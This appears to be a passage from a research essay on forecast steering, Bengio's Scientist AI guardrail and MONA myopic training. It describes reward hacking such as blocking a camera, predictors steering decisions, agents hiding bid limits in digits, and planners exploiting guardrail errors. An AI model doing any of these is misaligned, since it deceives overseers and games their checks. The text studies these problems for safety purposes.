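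In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because once somebody reads the answer, it describes the wrong world. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once people know the answer, but that question can have several correct answers. Suppose a startup's chance of success depends on its investors' confidence, so that forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be correct if announced. An oracle that picks one of these forecasts sets the startup's chance of success, and training could teach it to pick in ways nobody intended.

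Heitzig proposes reporting a range set by a fixed rule, so the oracle has nothing to choose. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the result with no forecast to the value that repeated announcements would settle on, which for the company would be 100 to 175. For the startup, a version of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives 10% to 90%. That range is free of manipulation but too wide to help anyone decide whether to invest.

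### Plans that nobody carries out

A city can avoid part of this problem by asking for a separate forecast for each plan, assuming the city adopts it. A forecast affects the outcome mainly by influencing which plan the city chooses, and each of these forecasts already assumes a choice.

But the city carries out only one of the plans. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes the standard point that we observe only one potential outcome in each case. A forecast that leads the city to reject a good plan may therefore never be corrected.

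*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows how a predictor could benefit from these unchecked forecasts. Suppose patients of a certain type in an intensive care unit have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. The predictor forecasts both chances of death, and the hospital chooses the care with the lower forecast. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a score nearer zero is better.

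| Forecast of death, ordinary care | Forecast of death, extra care | Hospital's choice | Actual chance of death | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Extra care | 20% | −0.50 |
| 90% | 95% | Ordinary care | 90% | −0.33 |

The false forecast of 95% earns the better score because deaths are easier to predict at a rate of 90% than at 20%. Nobody discovers that the forecast is false, because these patients never get extra care. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule for a single predictor can fix this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

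A predictor that learns only from old records has no direct incentive to do this. But Hudson lists several ways the incentive could arise, including when a predictor searches for high-scoring answers or when competing predictors are selected by their scores. For example, a city that renewed its contract each year with the most accurate forecasting firm would favour firms that steered it towards predictable plans, even if no firm intended to.

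Hudson's remedy is to use two or more predictors and score each by how much it beats the others. Two honest predictors score the same whichever care the hospital chooses, so neither gains by making patients' deaths more predictable. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each kind of care. If one predictor gives 95% for extra care and the other gives 20%, the hospital provides extra care, and the honest predictor beats its rival by 1.91 on average.

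Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this arrangement, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts alone. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only these zero-sum rules achieve this.

The proof assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities. If they are fallible, using the more favourable forecast for each plan would tend to select overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse. Hudson also proves the result for a decision-maker that averages two predictors' forecasts, provided its preferences meet a standard condition. Averaging seems the better rule for a city.

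The guarantee is weaker for rejected options, because a predictor loses nothing by misreporting one unless the error is so large that a rival could profit by exposing it. This matters for training a planner, because most of its drafts are never carried out. Hudson warns that a planner trained on steered forecasts would learn to propose what is easy to predict. The decision-maker can fix this by choosing partly at random among acceptable options, which rewards honest forecasts of each one. For example, the city could sometimes try a decent second choice without risking a terrible plan.

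Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities. During training, Hudson deliberately rewarded predictors for the effects of their forecasts on the choice of action. A single predictor became very accurate about the action the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's benefit levelled off. With zero-sum training, accuracy and benefit both kept rising.

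Zero-sum training also reduced steering in predictors that had already learned to steer. It worked faster than removing the reward for steering, as long as the two competing forecasts differed slightly. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but the two forecasts came from one model with small random variations. Predictors from different firms, with different information, would be a harder test.

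Honest competition would not help with plan B, because both predictors would correctly forecast the fall in the register.

### A predictor with no stake in the result

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It is meant to prevent steering by using a predictor that has no incentive to bring about any particular result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory in more detail. The predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data and a neutral starting point. Developers may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after people used its answers, so the city could not keep whichever version had the best record in use. Later results may go into the data for a new training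 run, but only as evidence.

The design also addresses the gap between the record and the world. Before training, a preparation step marks most sources as claims that somebody made. The register would enter the data as a report by the roads department that 300 people were injured, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the report was true. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn to do so because one fact can explain many claims. The number of people hurt would help explain hospital bills and insurance claims as well as the register. The city could then ask about injuries instead of reports, and a good predictor would predict that plan B does not reduce them.

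This would be a real advance on a predictor of the register, but Bengio and colleagues specify what the preparation step must achieve and give no algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that they have not fully solved ARC's problem, because the network could hold information that never appears in its statements.

The predictor can serve as a guardrail that blocks risky actions. Designers specify a harm, and the guardrail estimates how much an action would raise the log-odds of that harm, log(p/(1 − p)), compared with not taking the action. It blocks the action if the rise reaches a threshold. If the specified harm is more people getting hurt, plan B passes because it hurts nobody. To block plan B, the designers would have to count misleading the public as a harm too.

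Small risks can also add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the guardrail passes 50 actions that each add 0.09 to the log-odds of harm. If these increases accumulate, the log-odds rise by 4.5, which takes the probability of harm from 1% to about 48%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem, and their argument requires a separate check or assumption that the total risk stays acceptable. The city would need the same check to catch a plan split between January and June.

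Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose use would raise the risk of harm too far even with the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, developers give the predictor random settings. If these random starting points are grouped by their approximate distance from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is only a few lines long, so the theorem is reassuring only if C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

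Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because the example assumes independence, and a single mistaken belief, such as that flattering replies are harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors.

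Training the planner against the guardrail would weaken the argument further. Bengio and colleagues compare a hard-to-reach harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack, which training can find reliably only with a signal that shows when it is getting closer. Their predictor gets no such signal, but the planner would, because each approval or rejection gives it information about the guardrail's errors. Even if the predictor's errors are rare, scattered and unintended, the planner can find and combine them.

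The theorem would still hold, but many predictors that are safe with ordinary users would become dangerous with such a planner, and R might no longer be small. The predictor could remain disinterested, because training the planner need not change it, but the system as a whole would lack the protection the theorem seems to offer.

Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions and the safety of agents built around the predictor from their guarantees. They also write that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their argument therefore supports using the predictor to advise people, or to check a limited number of proposals from a planner that never receives the predictor's verdicts. It gives much less support to training a planner on the predictor's scores.

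### Testing with a planner that learns

Roger and colleagues' vault programs could show whether a tampering detector stays reliable under this kind of training, because the experimenter can always check whether the diamond is in the list. After training a detector, the experimenter would train one planner to write the protector's commands, rewarding it when the detector classifies the diamond as safe, and a second planner rewarded by the three checks instead. If the first planner kept the diamond in the vault and the second learned to fake the checks, the detector would be tracking the diamond itself, even under training pressure. If both learned to fake the checks, the detector's success on fixed examples would be weak evidence of its value in training.

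Detecting steering requires results for plans that were rejected because of the predictor's forecasts. A software team could use forecasts to decide which changes to adopt, and also try one rejected change in twenty on a copy of the system. Rejected changes will often turn out better than forecast even without steering, because underrated changes are more likely to be rejected. Steering would appear as extra pessimism about changes whose effects are hard to predict. If a single predictor showed this extra pessimism and a zero-sum pair of predictors with different information didn't, Hudson's result would extend beyond the toy world.

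Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starts, grouping them by their distance from the training target, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The search should include planners trained against each predictor, with attempts increasing from a hundred to a million. If the share of harmful plans that pass rises steeply with the number of attempts, the guardrail is unsafe as a source of training scores, however honest its forecasts are. A nearly flat share would be better evidence for training planners on the guardrail than the theorem provides.

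## What is lost when only plans the overseer understands are approved

A city that approves only plans it understands will sometimes turn down its best one. Suppose the planner proposes plan D, which removes the painted centre lines from residential streets. Drivers slow down when they can't see where their half of the road ends, and injuries fall by 35. The overseer doesn't know this about drivers, so plan D looks much like plan C, the safety campaign, since the overseer can't see why either forecast is high. The overseer rejects both and chooses plan A, which rebuilds the junctions and prevents only 20 injuries.

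### Move 37

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues use this move to show what MONA gives up. AlphaGo learned from winning and losing, so its training could reward a move that nobody understood. An overseer would have had little reason to approve the move in advance, so a planner trained with MONA would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn.

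They add that outcome grading worked so well here because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the measure may be flawed, a baffling plan that scores well could be a discovery, or it could lead to a situation that the measure scores incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues don't think people can generally tell the two apart. MONA gives up some discoveries to avoid rewarding these errors.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that move 37 was a good example. Lee thought hard about the move and did not dismiss it. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to follow the idea once it was on the board. Filan guessed that a good amateur would not have rated it highly in advance but that a top professional might have. He thinks some opening moves are better examples, because people had to read about ten moves ahead to see their point, in a game that typically lasts 200. Lindner suggested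 that a team of experts debating move 37 might have approved it.

If Filan is right, an overseer loses only the plans whose merits stay hidden after careful study, and can still approve many plans that people would not have thought of themselves. The loss can also shrink as people learn. For example, the city could try plan D on a few streets, see drivers slow down, and approve it the following year. But the overseer would then be learning from results and would have to check how each one came about, because a trial of plan B, the new reporting rule, would also look like a success.

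Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program under MONA, with approval from the value function of a program that plays like a 5-dan amateur, who is good but much weaker than a professional. The experiment would test how far the new program could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, though he did not think Google DeepMind should make the experiment a priority. Since nobody can rig the result of a Go game, the experiment would measure only the loss from approval, not its benefit.

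### Why developers may prefer to wait for results

Ngo doubts that developers will accept this handicap. AlphaGo's reward came from a short program that checked who had won. Approving its moves one at a time would have required an overseer who already understood the advantages of each, which Ngo thinks would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. A speech is similarly easier to judge after hearing the audience's reaction, and a business idea after someone has tried it. Ngo argues that if an overseer has to predict an action's result and then rate it, it would be simpler to look at the actual result.

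Ivan Vendrov, who warned in a comment on Ought's essay that maintainers would face pressure to optimise end to end, thought that systems built from understandable parts might still win because the parts can be reused. A company could train one network to turn a robot arm's camera images directly into movements. Or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network through a shared description of objects, which may be much cheaper because many products can share the cost of training each part.

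Developers have a commercial reason to build systems in parts, because they can reuse the parts. But that is a weak argument for approving only plans the overseer understands. Companies need the parts to fit together, and they can check that without anyone understanding why the action network chose a movement.

Ngo accepts that his objection has limits. Nobody can wait decades to score a plan, so training for very long plans has to rely on forecasts anyway. He also thinks the objection applies less to an AI that only proposes high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. The objection is strongest when results arrive within minutes or months, or when a simulator can run a task to completion many times with little compute. He expects most training to happen in simulation.

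### Letting the planner look a few steps ahead

Designers can choose a horizon between a single step and the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia, where M is the number of steps that training takes into account. With a horizon of three, training for the current step maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + rᴬ

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next three steps and rᴬ is the overseer's approval of the position the planner has reached by then. A horizon of one gives MONA, and a horizon as long as the task gives ordinary RL. The planner can therefore discover useful sequences of up to three steps that the overseer would not have foreseen.

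Rewards beyond the horizon can still have some effect. If the city uses a two-month horizon, training for January counts February's reward. But the planner's behaviour in February comes from training that counted March's reward, so March's reward indirectly affects January's behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues describe this effect as hard to predict but probably more benign than optimising for the distant reward directly.

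In the Camera Dropbox game, the designers want an agent to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and push in two. Experiments with this game varied the agent's horizon from 1 step to the full 50 and added random noise to the approval to imitate a less competent overseer. With exact approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour. Hacking appeared once the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the later reward, which happened at shorter horizons from some starting positions than from others.

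With noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed the task. Longer horizons helped because the real reward for pushing in a box could make up for errors in the approval. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced the intended behaviour. More noise raised the shortest horizon that worked but barely changed the longest, which depends on how many steps the hack takes. A worse overseer therefore leaves designers fewer horizons at which the agent does the task without cheating.

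The team also varied the length of the hack by using four semi-translucent boxes and changing whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the safe horizon was. In the city, a three-month horizon would stop the January transfer of the injury register from earning credit for June's narrower definition, but a six-month horizon would cover both steps. The designers could set the horizon precisely only if they already knew about the trick, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

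Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt. Filan objected that the noise was random, while people's mistakes have patterns. Lindner agreed that random noise is fairly harmless, because it is unlikely to reward every step of a subtle hack, and that systematic bias could be worse. For example, an overseer who always likes administrative tidying would approve the register's transfer every time. The sweep is good evidence that approval can be inaccurate and still useful, but it didn't test systematic bias.

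Longer horizons usually bring more measured reward, but not always. In the three-step problem where the short-sighted planner did better by luck, Lindner recalled rewards like these:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total after 1 step | Total after 2 | Total after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

A planner that looks one or three steps ahead takes the upper path, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path. Such reversals can happen whenever the first reward predicts the final result better than the second does. Filan suggested that they would be rare if each step's reward depended mainly on the previous step's reward, and Lindner found this assumption more natural than the ones his team had tried.

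Ordinary RL may also fail to find the better long plan. In a task that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent knew its own limit price and earned the difference between that limit and what it paid. The team expected agents trained over the whole series to take turns winning for a penny. The agents did try cooperating, sometimes by hiding their limits in the digits of their bids, but they settled into bidding up to their limits, as agents under MONA did. The team blamed the training set-up, so long horizons may still help in auctions, but the result shows that developers can get less from ordinary RL than its theoretical advantage suggests.

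### What an overseer can learn to approve

Besides adjusting the horizon, designers can reduce the loss from requiring approval by using a stronger overseer. Shah thinks Ngo compares the planner with too weak an overseer. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of many AI assistants, and designers train the next AI on the results. In debate, the human judge and one of the two AIs can together oversee the other AI, and together they may well be more capable than it. A planner trained in either way never has to surpass its overseer, but it can surpass any unaided person and works much faster than the overseer.

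Ngo had already argued that a judge in a debate about what to do would benefit greatly from seeing how earlier actions had turned out. Shah concedes that if the planner must be more capable than its overseer, step-by-step approval has little advantage over ordinary RL. Ngo broadly agreed with Shah about where they differed, and said the answer would depend on what actually happens during amplification. How much is lost then depends on how far these methods can strengthen an overseer, which Ngo and Shah left open.

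Lindner is optimistic because he thinks people can judge a plan more easily than they can make one. He often reads a student's research proposal and recognises a great idea that he would not have had himself. An agent that learned from his feedback could therefore become a better researcher than he is, and one that learned from better researchers could go further. He also thinks designers should make each step as long as they can without letting the model do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible within that step. Stronger oversight would allow longer steps.

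Recognising a promising proposal is easier than knowing whether it will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) notes that many promising-looking research ideas turn out to be ineffective when tried. It describes a benchmark, built from ideas and results in conference papers, for predicting results without running the experiments. The paper's hypothesis is that language models can do this better than human experts because they can absorb far more papers and results. The team also tested its system on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had implemented.

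*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains fairly small models to pick the better of two research ideas, because nobody can run hundreds of experiments to find the best one. The training data contain 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards, and the better idea in each pair is the one that scored higher. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) studies a similar question and cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues in *Nature* on predicting the results of social science experiments.

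This research could make it easier to judge plans in advance, but it doesn't help the overseer understand them. A model that only predicts which plan will do best is an outcome predictor, and one that learns from leaderboards will favour whatever raises leaderboard scores. If the overseer approves plans solely because the model ranks them highest, the planner can learn to produce plans that nobody understands. Asking the model for its reasons, and approving a plan only when they make sense to the overseer, would restore MONA's protection, provided they are the real reasons for its prediction.

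A benchmark of this kind could therefore measure how much is lost by requiring understanding. Researchers would compare how often the model alone picks the better idea with how often an expert picks it after reading the model's reasons. Suppose the better of two ideas scores 10 points higher, the model picks it 75% of the time, and the expert picks it 65% of the time. Requiring understanding then loses an average of one point per choice. The benchmark should also include ideas that score well for bad reasons, such as contaminated test data, because the expert's inspection is supposed to catch them.

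### Byrnes's assessment

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, considered a version of this approach proposed by the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky. Byrnes later identified this version with MONA. In it, an AI thinks privately and then proposes a step, and people audit some of the proposals. Training never passes a signal back through events in the real world. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid rewarding an AI for gaining money or influence through its actions, since later benefits would not count towards its score.

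Byrnes considers this only part of a safety case. Auditors care about the future, so an AI that predicts audits well will form expectations about the future too, and it may come to want some futures more than others. These wants would not lower its scores as long as they led to proposals that auditors liked. They would matter later, if the AI saw a chance to act on them before anyone could correct it. Byrnes therefore thinks developers also need a way to shape what the AI wants, probably by working on its internal processes. Farquhar and colleagues similarly say that MONA may be necessary for very capable systems but is not sufficient.

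Byrnes expects the loss to be very large for AI capable of transforming society, though he allows that the systems available when he wrote might lose nothing or even benefit. Much of the loss arises because the auditor lacks context. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about the design so far. Byrnes argues that to guide training, the auditor would have to pick this email out of perhaps a million similar ones that would not advance the project. In the extreme case, auditing would amount to redoing the project. He expects particular trouble with steps meant to gather information, and with steps like AlphaGo's move 37.

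The email example is more persuasive than the figure of a million. An engineer can check a bolt against its rated load, but no standard specifies which questions are worth asking in the middle of a project. Training, however, compares only the proposals the planner makes. A planner that has learned from human engineers will make mostly sensible proposals, and an auditor who favours the useful ones slightly more often than chance can still improve the planner.

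The planner could also supply the missing context by explaining its proposal. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it makes single-step reward hacking more likely. Byrnes predicts that explanations would become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever auditors could not check them. Designers would have to either use more of their auditors' time or expose them to more persuasion.

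### Whether the cost is worth paying now

Lindner considered ordinary chatbot training almost MONA already, but in June 2025 he said that models trained for longer reasoning often received a reward only at the end. He also said that people typically used "process supervision" to mean rewarding each step while still optimising the total reward.

A call for research proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy prompted one of MONA's designers and a sceptical researcher to debate whether this should change. The sceptic guessed that the AI systems that developers would use to speed up safety research would not do long-term reward hacking that people couldn't see. He or she advised developers to spend their effort elsewhere, for example on using weaker models where possible, or on control, meaning precautions that limit the damage if an AI misbehaves.

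The designer gave the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because its code then runs faster. Nobody notices during training, and when errors appear after release, the developers conclude that it is hard to anticipate everything. If they also trained an agent with MONA, they might find that its code caused far fewer of these bugs, even though they had never identified the original problem. The sceptic found this plausible and thought it would become much more likely once such failures appeared in released products.

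They disagreed about what to do before then. The sceptic thought the benefit of shorter horizons was so obvious that developers would adopt them as soon as long-term optimisation caused trouble, and would gain little from earlier methods tested in toy settings. The designer agreed that nobody needed to use MONA yet, but warned that a first attempt made in an emergency would go badly. The designer thought the biggest open question by far was how to provide approval that makes the model perform well, and doubted that anyone had tried to answer it. In Heath's later pilot, agents with learned approval avoided hacking but barely learned the task, which suggests that the designer was right to expect difficulty.

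The sceptic named two findings that would change the advice. One was that MONA loses very little value, and the other was decent evidence that it solves invisible long-term hacking with catastrophic consequences. If MONA loses 5% of a project's value, and a hidden hack it would have prevented destroys the value of ten projects, then MONA is worth using when more than one project in 200 would contain such a hack. If it loses 30%, the threshold is about one in 33. Catastrophic hacks would destroy far more, so MONA could be worth using even if it loses a large share of a project's value, as long as such hacks are not extremely rare.

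An experiment with coding agents could estimate how often hidden hacks occur and how much harm they do. Researchers would train some agents with ordinary RL and others with MONA, on projects lasting an hour, a day and a week. Both groups would get the same total budget, including the time people spend on approval, because Lindner thinks that approval probably costs more than MONA saves in computation. Unaided engineers would rate some of the MONA agents, and engineers with AI assistants would rate the others. Months later, the researchers would count the bugs in each agent's code and the hours needed to fix them, and estimate the value of the features that worked.

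Byrnes would expect MONA's disadvantage to grow with the length of the project, as the engineers fall further behind on context. If the disadvantage stayed at a few percent even for week-long projects, his main reason for expecting a very large one would look much weaker. If AI assistants closed most of the gap, that would support Shah's view over Ngo's. MONA's designers would expect some of the ordinary agents' advantage to disappear once the later bugs were counted. If it didn't, and week-long projects lost about a third of their value under MONA, it would be hard to recommend MONA for ordinary software work, and the case for using it would depend on tasks where a single hidden failure could be catastrophic.
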